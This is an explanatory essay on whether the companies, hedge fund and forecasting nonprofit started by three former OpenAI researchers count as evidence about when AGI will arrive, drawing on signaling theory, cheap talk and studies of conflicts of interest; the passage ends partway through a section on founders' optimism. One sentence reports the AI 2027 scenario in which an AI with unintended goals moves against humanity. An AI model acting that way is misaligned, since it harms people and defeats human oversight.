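# Companies, funds and forecasting nonprofits founded by former OpenAI researchers on their beliefs about when AGI will arrive

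## Who are the three founders, and what did each build?

In 2024 three researchers left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Each then started an organisation that would have little purpose unless AI were about to become far more capable, and each now has a fortune, a career or a reputation that depends on the future of AI. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness. Daniel Kokotajlo set up the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts.

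People who have worked at a leading AI lab presumably know things that outsiders don't, so it is natural to take their view of the future more seriously when they stake their money or careers on it. How much more seriously, if at all, should depend on exactly what they believe, so the terms need to be defined first.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including writing, planning, programming, research, and most other desk work. The journalist Sharon Goldman defines it similarly in her profile of Aschenbrenner, as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence (Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. News reports often use the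 word more loosely. For example, ABC News, in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, explained it as AI systems that are smarter than humans, which makes it nearly the same as AGI.

The difference matters because a forecaster may expect superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately or much later. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that is the AI Futures Project's best-known publication, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. This summary comes from *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a volunteer who helped write the scenario.

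In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. People usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, but two people with the same median can disagree a lot about earlier and later dates. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2030 for AGI. The first gives it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 95% chance by the end of 2035, while the second gives it 25% and 60%. The second thinks AGI by the end of 2027 is five times as likely as the first does, and would have much better reason to buy an investment that pays off only if AGI comes that soon. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the second would also be less surprised, having given that outcome a 40% chance when the first gave it 5%.

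The median can also differ from the most likely year. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 30% and 2028 15%, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research enough to cause runaway progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. They kept the scenario centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been inconvenient. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post recommends reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which is a fair description, though readers could not infer it from the title.

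The nonprofit now gives dates for the Automated Coder because a timeline needs a milestone that people could recognise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate at the time was mid-2028. This is not a date for AGI, since a company might reach that point with AI that was still poor at plenty of other work.

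### The founders

Sutskever, the most senior of the three, co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI far more intelligent than its makers. He was also on the board that briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for the decision. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*). Gross is a former AI executive at Apple, and Levy worked with Sutskever at OpenAI (Fortune, 2024).

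Safe Superintelligence is a private company with outside shareholders. In the founding statement on its website, it promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and a business model that shields the work from short-term commercial pressure. Its investors include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Greenoaks and DST Global and, since July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which announced its investment alongside a deal to supply computing power. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total investment at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from NVIDIA. As of 14 November 2026, the company had no product on the market and had published no research, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch (*Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026)).

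Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023, soon after his previous employer, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. He maintains that the real reason was a memo he wrote warning of weak security against foreign spies, but OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason. Two months after the firing, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might arrive and how unready governments and investors were, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. Hedge funds pool money from wealthy people and institutions and trade with it, usually with more freedom than ordinary investment funds.

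The fund is a limited partnership. According to Goldman, its first backers were the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Family offices, institutions and endowments invested later. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. By November it managed more than $10 billion, mainly in private investments, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

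Kokotajlo was known as a forecaster before OpenAI hired him. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year guess at how AI would develop, which many readers later thought had held up well. At OpenAI he worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher, a job that Astral Codex Ten notes limited what he could say publicly about the future. He resigned in April 2024, according to the encyclopaedia article *AI Futures Project*. He explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Work on the project began that summer, although the encyclopaedia article gives its founding date as 2025, the year *AI 2027* was published.

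The AI Futures Project is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American charity. It has no shares and cannot legally pay out profits to the people who run it. Most of its income comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one large individual donor. In September 2025, on its page at the crowdfunding site Manifund, it reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and another $3.05 million from private donors (Manifund's *AI Futures Project*). Together, these are less than a thousandth of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

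The three founders may not have come to expect an early AGI independently. Sutskever led the team on which Aschenbrenner worked, Kokotajlo worked in the same building, and Daniel Gross co-founded Sutskever's company and helped seed Aschenbrenner's fund. A longtime AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's essay packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. If so, the three may agree partly because they all worked at OpenAI.

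| | Safe Superintelligence | Situational Awareness | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Sutskever, with Gross and Levy | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
| Form | Private company | Hedge fund (limited partnership) | Tax-exempt charity |
| Source of money | Venture capital firms, Nvidia | Outside investors, most of the founder's own wealth | Grants and private donors |
| What the founder gains if AGI comes early | Very valuable shares, provided that his company builds it | Rising investments, and fees | Credit for a correct forecast |
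| What the founder loses if AGI comes late | Investors' patience, years of work | Savings, clients, reputation | Reputation, probably some donors |

The last two rows are inferred from how each venture supports itself, and they are less precise than they look in a table. Sutskever would not benefit from early AGI if a competitor built it first, and a later date might suit him better because his company would have more time. Early AGI would vindicate Kokotajlo as a forecaster, but by his own account of the risks it might also be a catastrophe for everyone, including him. In *AI 2027*, an AI with goals its makers did not intend could move against humanity as early as 2030.

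### Two readings of a stake

One argument for listening to these founders is that they acted on their beliefs. Someone who puts his savings into a claim about AGI, or gives up a career for it, stands to lose something if he is wrong, while someone who only announces on a podcast that AGI is three years off loses nothing. Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at the AI company Anthropic, defended the fund to Goldman along these lines, describing the message as "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is."

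The less flattering answer is that a founder who has raised money on a forecast, hired people on the strength of it and become known for it will find it hard to give up. Unlike a commentator with no venture, a fund manager who changes his mind has to explain to his clients why they are still paying him. Some of Aschenbrenner's critics go further and suspect that he started the fund to profit from a dubious forecast. One former colleague told Goldman that many people agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but still disapprove of raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified."

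Douglas defended the fund as a "theory of change", by which he meant that Aschenbrenner was using it to gain a credible voice in the financial world. Perhaps unintentionally, this defence also gives a reason to discount the fund as evidence. If Aschenbrenner's stake is partly meant to make people believe him, it is also a form of advertising, and an observer who gives it full weight as evidence is responding as he hoped.

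The two readings can both be true, partly because they concern different moments. Founding a venture in June 2024 is some evidence of what the founder believed then. In 2026 he has a venture to look after, which puts a pressure on what he says that did not exist before. A founder can start out sincere and gradually become a poor judge of his own forecast. Separate bodies of research address when an expensive act is evidence of belief and how much a stake biases later forecasts.

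### Four claims that a venture might support

Much of the confusion about these ventures comes from asking whether they are "evidence for AGI" without saying which claim the evidence is for. There are at least four:

1. The founder is sincere.
2. AGI is possible.
3. AGI will come by a given date.
4. A particular strategy will profit from it.

The size of a founder's investment can show that they believe their forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is true. Someone who sells their house because they think the world will end on Friday clearly believes it, and their neighbours can still reasonably doubt it. To conclude that a founder's forecast is true, we would also need reason to think that their beliefs about when AGI will arrive tend to be right. Having worked at OpenAI might be some evidence of that.

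Believing that AGI is possible is likewise a much weaker claim than believing it will arrive by a particular date. Safe Superintelligence's founding statement opens with "Superintelligence is within reach" but gives no year. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 could sign it, provided the investors were willing to wait. So the company's existence may show that Sutskever and his backers think superintelligence can be built, but it is almost no evidence of when they expect it.

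People easily mistake a fund's profit for proof that its founder was right about when AGI will arrive, because profit is so definite. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if AGI "were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x", meaning that share prices would leap if other investors suddenly came to expect it. Such a bet makes money when investors' expectations change. That may happen years before AGI arrives, or without it arriving at all, because makers of chips and electricity prosper while companies are building data centres, whatever those eventually produce. The bet can also lose money even as forecasters expect AGI sooner. Aschenbrenner's fund collapsed in July 2026, although the AI Futures Project had slightly shortened its timelines in its update for the second quarter of that year.

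"Profit" fits the other two ventures only loosely. Sutskever's strategy assumes that a small laboratory can reach superintelligence safely without selling anything along the way, while competing with much larger rivals that have products and customers. Kokotajlo's assumes that detailed public scenarios will help people prepare. Either man could be right about the date and wrong about the strategy, or the reverse. Kokotajlo's is the only one of the three ventures whose product is forecasts of the date, which makes its forecasts the easiest to check but also means that he earns his living by making them.

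## When is a costly act evidence for a forecast?

A sacrifice is good evidence that someone holds a belief only if a person without the belief would have been unwilling to make it. The size of the sacrifice alone therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He imagined an employer who can't tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Poor workers produce 1 unit and good workers produce 2, and the employer pays applicants whatever he expects them to produce. Applicants can buy education. An amount y costs a poor worker y but a good worker only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. In this example, education doesn't increase what anyone produces.

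Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A good worker can raise his wage by 1 at a cost of 0.75, so he studies. The same education would cost a poor worker 1.5, so he doesn't. The employer finds that his educated workers do produce 2, so he keeps the rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works the same way. Below 1, poor workers would also gain from meeting it, and above 2, even good workers wouldn't.

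The same condition applies to forecasts. Let R be the value to a researcher of being thought to expect early AGI, perhaps because it brings him attention or influence. Some researchers (believers) do expect it, and others (pretenders) don't but want to seem to. An act separates the two groups if it costs believers less than R and pretenders more than R. Suppose, for illustration, that R is $1 million, and that locking up savings for ten years costs a believer $500,000 and a pretender $2 million. Only believers will do it. If investors become so keen on AI that R rises to $3 million, pretenders will do it too, and the act will no longer separate the two groups, even though its cost hasn't changed.

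Signaling in this model doesn't have to be deliberate. Spence writes that an applicant who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and a founder may likewise have no interest in impressing anyone. Spence also notes that the cost of a signal can depend on one quality and not another. Quitting a secure job is easier for people who are rich, ambitious or very sure of themselves, so it may be evidence of any of those traits instead of a belief about AGI.

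In Spence's model, an employer hires successive groups of workers, sees how they perform, and corrects his beliefs about what education predicts. Observers can't do this for AI ventures, because nobody has seen AGI arrive, or fail to arrive, after several waves of them. Any claim to know what founding an AI venture predicts is therefore based on theory or on analogies with other industries.

### What talk can convey

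Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that people can learn from what others say, even though a false statement is as easy to make as a true one. In their example, a firm must put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the firm learns nothing by asking.

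Most speakers are somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed speaker who can credibly say only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Communication can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a version that is easy to restate in terms of forecasts.

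Suppose a forecaster knows the right probability of AGI within five years, and his listeners start out thinking that every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. He wants them to settle on a figure 10 points above the truth. He can't credibly give them the exact number, because they know he would add 10, and if they subtracted 10 he would add 20. The most he can credibly tell them is whether the number is below or above 30%. They will then settle on 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. If the true number is exactly 30%, he wants them to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. If it is lower, he prefers them to believe 15%, and if it is higher, 65%, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wanted to push them up by 25 points or more, they would learn nothing from what he says.

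A fund manager who wants clients to invest whatever the truth about AGI is in an even worse position. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a speaker always wants the same response, and no information gets through. The problem is probably less severe in practice. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and a well-known forecaster suffers some harm from a bad miss, so his forecasts are not purely cheap talk. Listeners can also consult more experts, one of the remedies listed in the *New Palgrave* dictionary's entry on *Cheap Talk*. That presumably helps less when the experts all worked at the same company and have reasons to lean the same way.

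### When the venture pays everyone

Founding a venture is not obviously better evidence that someone believes a forecast than their saying so. The founder gives up a good job and spends years on the project, but is also paid if the venture is well funded.

A researcher might earn $1 million a year at an AI lab and be offered $1.5 million a year by backers to run a company premised on early AGI. Accepting makes him half a million dollars a year better off whether or not he believes the premise, and any benefit from being believed is extra. The act should cost believers less than R, but it costs pretenders less than R too, because they also gain money by accepting. Both would accept, so an outsider learns little about the researcher's beliefs from seeing him take the offer.

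In one version of Spence's model, every applicant gets the same education because the employer would assume that anyone without it was a poor worker, so the employer learns nothing from it. Spence also says that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. By the same reasoning, an AI company founded while investors are competing to fund AI researchers is weaker evidence of its founder's beliefs than the same company founded when hardly anyone would fund it.

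This problem is much less serious for the AI Futures Project than for Safe Superintelligence or Situational Awareness. Someone who only pretended to believe a forecast in order to get rich would be unwise to start a small charity, though someone who wanted an audience still might.

### From the act to the belief, and from the belief to the truth

If a venture does show that its founder is sincere, how much should that change anyone's mind about AGI? A calculation with invented numbers helps answer this.

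Let 50% of AI researchers believe in early AGI if it is in fact near, and 25% if it is not. Let believers found ventures 20% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time. For every 1,000 researchers, this gives:

| | If AGI is near | If AGI is not near |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 500 | 250 |
| Believers who found ventures | 100 | 50 |
| Others who found ventures | 50 | 75 |
| All founders | 150 | 125 |

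A randomly chosen researcher has a 15% chance of founding a venture if AGI is near and a 12.5% chance if it isn't. Founding one is therefore 0.15/0.125 = 1.2 times as likely if AGI is near, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. To update on the act, an observer multiplies his prior odds by this ratio. If he thought there was a 40% chance that AGI was near, his odds were 2 to 3, or about 0.67. They rise to 0.8, a probability of about 44%.

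The same act gives him much stronger evidence about what the founder believes. Before the venture, he should have thought it 35% likely that this researcher believed in early AGI, and afterwards about 52% likely. That is a rise of 17 points, compared with only four for his estimate for AGI.

A more demanding act would be stronger evidence, up to a limit. If only believers ever founded ventures, founding one would prove that the founder believed in early AGI. That belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.25 = 2, so it would raise the probability of early AGI from 40% to 57%. A greater sacrifice would not raise it further, because the only remaining doubt would be whether people who believe in early AGI tend to be right.

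The calculation assumes that equally convinced researchers are equally likely to found ventures, whether or not AGI is near. This could be false. Real progress might make funding easier to get, so that more non-believers found companies when AGI is near. A new company would then provide some extra evidence about whether AGI is near, although an observer could get most of it by looking at the progress directly. The calculation also treats belief as yes-or-no, which is crude, since the researchers who act may be the ones with the best evidence.

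If the founder's belief was already public, the act adds even less evidence. Suppose he first published a 165-page essay predicting early AGI, and that 40% of believers but only 2% of other researchers would write such an essay. The essay makes it about 92% likely that he is a believer and raises the chance that AGI is near from 40% to 55%. If he then starts a venture, with the same 20% and 10% rates as before, that chance rises to 56%. The venture therefore adds about one point for someone who has read the essay, compared with four points for someone who knew nothing about him, and nothing for someone who was already sure he was sincere.

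So a researcher's decision not to found a venture is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. With these numbers, learning that a researcher hasn't founded one lowers the probability that AGI is near from 40% to about 39%. It may be even weaker evidence when the people the researcher would want to convince already know what the researcher thinks. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) extended Spence's model to employers who have some direct knowledge of applicants, and found that some of the best workers skip the signal because well-informed firms hire them anyway.

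If three founders acted independently and each act had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 1.73, enough to raise a probability of 40% to 54%. But if the founders picked up their views from a common source at OpenAI, the second and third ventures add little to the first.

### What the act costs the person who does it

What Aschenbrenner expected to lose when he started the fund in 2024 bears on whether he was sincere then. His large loss in July 2026 came two years later, so it doesn't show that he meant what he said.

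A bet can reveal what someone believes because its expected return depends on their beliefs. Suppose a researcher can put $1 million of his own money into an investment that returns $3 million if AI advances quickly and nothing if it doesn't. If he gives fast progress a 50% chance, he expects to make $500,000. If he gives it 10%, he expects to lose $700,000, and will stay away unless convincing others that he expects fast progress is worth more than that to him. Placing the bet is therefore evidence of what he believed, whether or not it pays off.

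Now suppose that $950,000 of the million belongs to clients, and that the researcher keeps a fifth of any profit they make. The sceptic still expects to lose $35,000 on his own $50,000, but he also has a 10% chance of collecting $380,000 from his clients' profit, an expected gain of $38,000. Overall he expects to gain $3,000 before charging any other fee, so he would accept a bet that he would have refused if all the money were his own.

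Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in, has a similar effect in companies. A founder who contributes mostly work can make a fortune if the company succeeds, while the investors bear most of the financial loss if it fails. The founder does lose the years, but a capable AI researcher whose start-up failed can probably find another well-paid job. The investors' money is evidence of their own beliefs rather than the founder's, and it isn't very strong evidence, because a venture capital firm with dozens of investments can sensibly back a company that it gives a one-in-ten chance of success if the payoff would be large enough.

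Aschenbrenner's spokesperson said that almost all of his net worth was in the fund, which counts in his favour. How much depends on what he put in at the start, when he was in his early twenties and most of his lifetime earnings were presumably still to come. Money that a manager makes from a fund and leaves there is also at risk, but he didn't have it to give up when he founded the fund.

### How belief changes the value of money

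A believer and a sceptic can also value the same sacrifice differently because they disagree about what money will be worth. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI may kill everyone, has not added to his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Most people would find ten years without pension contributions alarming, but Soares doesn't expect to need the pension, so by his own reckoning he has given up very little.

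Soares's policy can still be a good signal. Spence's condition requires the act to cost believers less than non-believers, and the policy would be costly for someone who expected to grow old. But what it would cost other people doesn't measure the strength of his conviction.

It is less clear what belief the policy is evidence of. Elon Musk also tells people not to save for retirement, but his reason is the opposite of Soares's. As Fortune reported, he expects AI and robots to transform the world so thoroughly that their savings "won't matter". Skipping a pension is also weak evidence of when someone expects AGI, because a 30-year-old who expects AI to change everything by 2050 has almost as much reason to do it as one who expects the change by 2030.

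Smoking by AI researchers would have the same weakness as evidence. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on CBS that some AI researchers were taking up smoking because they believed AI would cure cancer, as TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK's *Some AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking as a 'Flex'* (2026) noted that he gave no evidence. If any researchers are doing this, smoking meets Spence's condition rather well, since it should frighten a sceptic much more than a believer. But a young smoker usually has decades before cancer becomes likely, so the habit is compatible with very long timelines.

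A founder who takes a pay cut gives up income over a period of years, and what it costs him depends on how he values each of those years. Suppose the cut is $100,000 a year for 20 years. A sceptic counts it as $2 million, ignoring interest. Someone who expects money to stop mattering in four years counts only the first four, or $400,000. OpenAI has itself raised this possibility with investors, warning them that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*

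Belief in early AGI can also make money more valuable to the believer. Suppose our founder thinks that whatever people own when AGI arrives will fix their position permanently, so he counts every dollar he could save before then as ten. The four years of lost pay now cost him $4 million, twice what they cost the sceptic. Taking a pay cut would then suggest that someone doesn't expect AGI soon. Shares in a leading AI lab are a more realistic example. Someone who thinks the lab is about to build AGI will value them more than someone who doesn't, so believers will find it harder to give them up, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do when he left OpenAI.

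Economists disagree about which effect is stronger. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) gives two reasons to value future money less. If AI is going to make people much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later, and if AI may kill them, they may never get to spend it. Both should make people less willing to save, which pushes up interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes instead that a household's wealth will determine how much AI labour it controls. Households then have a strong reason to save before the technology arrives, although their efforts cancel out because they are competing for shares. Interest rates rise in this model too, so high rates would not show which motive caused them. But rates may also fall. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets drops to near zero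 while annual growth jumps from 2% to 11%.

People who have thought about changing their own plans are also divided. When Annapurna (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, the first two people to reply opposed the idea. One argued that anyone who feared a permanent underclass had a reason to stay out of it and no reason to save less. The other said that even with an 80% chance of being dead in two years, you would need a plan for the remaining 20%.

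To judge how much a founder has sacrificed, an outsider has to know what use the founder expects money to have in the future. Aschenbrenner's choice of a hedge fund is at least a hint that he expects money to stay useful for a while, because there would be little point in building a fortune that became worthless before he could use it.

### Private knowledge shown in action

The best argument for taking these ventures seriously is that their founders had seen things they were not free to describe. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publish the results of an unreleased model, but he can resign and start a company. On this view, outsiders who see him do so learn something about evidence they could not get any other way.

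The argument is stronger if insiders are much better judges than the average researcher. Suppose 80% of them believe in early AGI if it is near and only 20% if it is not. If believers still found ventures at a rate of 20% and nonbelievers at 10%, the likelihood ratio of founding a venture rises from 1.2 to 1.5, which would move an outsider's 40% prior to 50%. Learning directly that an insider believes in early AGI would move it to 73%. The better informed insiders are, the more an outsider gains by asking them what they believe, perhaps in an anonymous survey, instead of inferring it from their careers.

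Sutskever certainly had private knowledge, as chief scientist of the company then widely considered the leader. It is less obvious that private knowledge produced the other two founders' beliefs. Kokotajlo wrote while at OpenAI that his median forecast was already 2029 when he joined in early 2022, and that outsiders could work out most of his reasons from public information. Aschenbrenner had published his case in an essay. To the extent that the essay contained what insiders thought, starting his fund gave no further evidence of their views.

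The knowledge would also have to help predict when AGI will arrive. Knowing how a lab's latest training runs went is useful for predicting the next model or two, but much less useful for predicting whether an unexpected obstacle will hold up progress four years later. This knowledge also becomes outdated. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's newer employees had seen several generations of models that the founders could know only from outside.

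It is also unclear whether the knowledge caused the act, because each founder had another reason to look for something new. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, so starting the fund meant giving up the next best job he could have found, not his job at OpenAI. Sutskever had voted to remove a chief executive who was back in charge within days. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. That would matter less to him if he thought AGI was far away, but it is still a judgement about the company rather than about when AGI will arrive.

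Leaving is also an odd response to learning that your employer is about to build AGI. A researcher who was sure of that might want to keep his shares, or stay close enough to influence what happened. If he left to start a rival laboratory from nothing, he presumably thought it had time to catch up. Founding Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 makes more sense for someone who expected superintelligence in five or ten years than in one. The colleagues who stayed had access to much the same information, so their decisions should count as evidence too.

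Inside knowledge can mislead even when all the other premises hold. Around 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Secret intelligence estimates of Soviet nuclear forces convinced him that the world could not avoid nuclear war for long. He and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, declined to join RAND's very generous pension plan because they didn't think they would live to collect. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the story from Ellsberg's memoir and compares it with the reports of AI researchers who smoke.

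Ellsberg and Enthoven were sincere, had information that the public did not, and gave up real money, but the war did not come. That alone doesn't prove that they were foolish, since the world may have been lucky. But the secret estimates wrongly put the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles when the United States was ahead, and which country led was much easier to establish than the date of a war.

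## How much do stakes bend forecasts?

Ellsberg got his information through RAND, which had a stake in it because its money came largely from the Air Force. The Air Force would build much of the American response to Soviet missiles, so it stood to gain from high estimates of their number. The estimates could have leaned high without anyone lying. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives a forecaster a reason to prefer one answer over another, and an honest forecaster may never notice its effect.

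### How a stake gets into a forecast

Suppose a fund manager thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, and his clients pay him because they think it's likely. The crudest thing he can do is lie and tell them 60%.

He may instead persuade himself to raise his estimate to 60% through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. He accepts an impressive test result after a quick reading but scrutinizes a disappointing one line by line, and he ends up believing the number he gives.

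Selective attention is even harder to detect. The manager spends his days reading about chip orders and talking to engineers who have just seen a model do something startling. He seldom meets people whose offices AI has barely changed. Even if he judges each piece of evidence fairly, his sample may be skewed.

Funders and colleagues can also put pressure on a founder. A few people respond by saying things they don't believe. More of them probably keep their doubts to themselves, or never start work that might embarrass the firm, but still believe what they do say.

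Selection can make founders' forecasts earlier than their profession's without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 400 researchers split equally among median AGI dates of 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, for an average of 2034. If only the 2028 group starts companies and funds, and investors back the most confident of them, the public hears from founders whose dates are six years earlier than the profession's average, even though every founder held that view before having any money at stake.

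A costly act that meets Spence's condition can rule out deliberate exaggeration, but not other distortions, such as motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning may even strengthen the signal, because someone who has talked himself into a forecast will give up more to act on it.

### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale. Afterwards, analysts at that bank and at banks that had no part in the sale tell investors whether to buy the shares, which allows an unusually clean comparison between the two groups.

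*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on them within a year, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other firms. A year after the recommendation, the underwriters' picks had done 5.3% worse on average than shares of similar-sized companies, while the other analysts' picks had done 13.1% better. The medians were 11.6% worse and 3.5% better, so a few big winners don't explain the gap.

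Michaely and Womack set up their study partly to test whether underwriters' analysts make better recommendations because they know their clients well. The underwriters' picks did worse than those of other analysts. Weaker analysis overall doesn't explain this, since 12 of 14 brokerage firms did better with companies they had not brought to market than with those they had. The timing is also consistent with underwriters stepping in to prop up clients whose shares were slipping. Shares that underwriters recommended had lagged by 1.6% over the preceding 30 days, while those that other analysts recommended had gained 4.1%.

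Investors seem to have allowed for some of this. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around anyone else's, though that difference could be chance. Any discount was small compared with the 18-point gap between the two groups a year later.

These returns cannot show what the analysts privately thought. An analyst who had spent months helping to sell a company had plenty of reason to keep admiring it. A company may also have picked the bank whose analyst already liked it most. Michaely and Womack surveyed about 30 investment professionals, who favoured conflict of interest as the explanation, but that is a small sample of people describing their own profession.

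*Conflict or Credibility*, a paper on the market for underwriting, argues that analysts with a conflict of interest gave investors a credible signal of good inside news that companies could not safely announce themselves because of liability under securities law. That may have been true of some companies, but it fits badly with the 1990–91 sample, where these analysts' recommendations were followed, on average, by a poor year.

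If employers reward optimism, an industry can become optimistic without anyone ordering it. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tracked the job moves of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher earnings than their peers were 90% more likely to move to a more prestigious firm and 38% less likely to move to a less prestigious one. These are relative changes, so the chance of moving up may still have been small. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten and so had a direct interest in.

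The same study compared the stock market boom of 1996–2000 with the ten years before it. Accuracy mattered less for careers during the boom, and optimism probably mattered more. Founders who raised money for AI ventures from 2024 onwards did so in conditions more like the boom.

Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts biased their earnings forecasts to please company managers and get better access to private information. The pattern held whether or not the analyst's firm did investment banking. An AI forecaster who depends on friends at the labs for news might feel similar pressure, even at a nonprofit.

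### Who pays for the drug trial

Medicine has far more evidence on this than finance, and that evidence helps explain how competent people who follow the rules can still reach convenient answers. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have.

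The sponsored studies were no sloppier than the others on the standard checklist of methodological faults, and they did better on blinding, the practice of keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must have come from something the checklist doesn't cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists some likely sources, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions. The review found some evidence of spin, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, although this finding rests on only six papers.

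Part of the difference may be innocent, since a company is unlikely to pay for a big trial of a drug it expects to fail. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are so high that much of the success must come from companies choosing promising drugs and researchers citing the trials that worked.

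AGI forecasters have even more room for choice than researchers running a drug trial. They choose the milestone, the trend to extend and the year to extend it from. Two people can arrive at dates ten years apart because one chose a benchmark on which AI was improving quickly and the other chose the share of office work that AI does unaided. If both calculated correctly, an outsider who checks only the calculations will find nothing wrong with either forecast.

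### What new owners think of their chances

Founders, unlike analysts, have their own money and time at risk. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become small-business owners, most by starting a business. Half worked at least 60 hours a week on the business, and two thirds had put in at least $10,000 at 1985 prices, so they had a strong incentive to judge their chances carefully.

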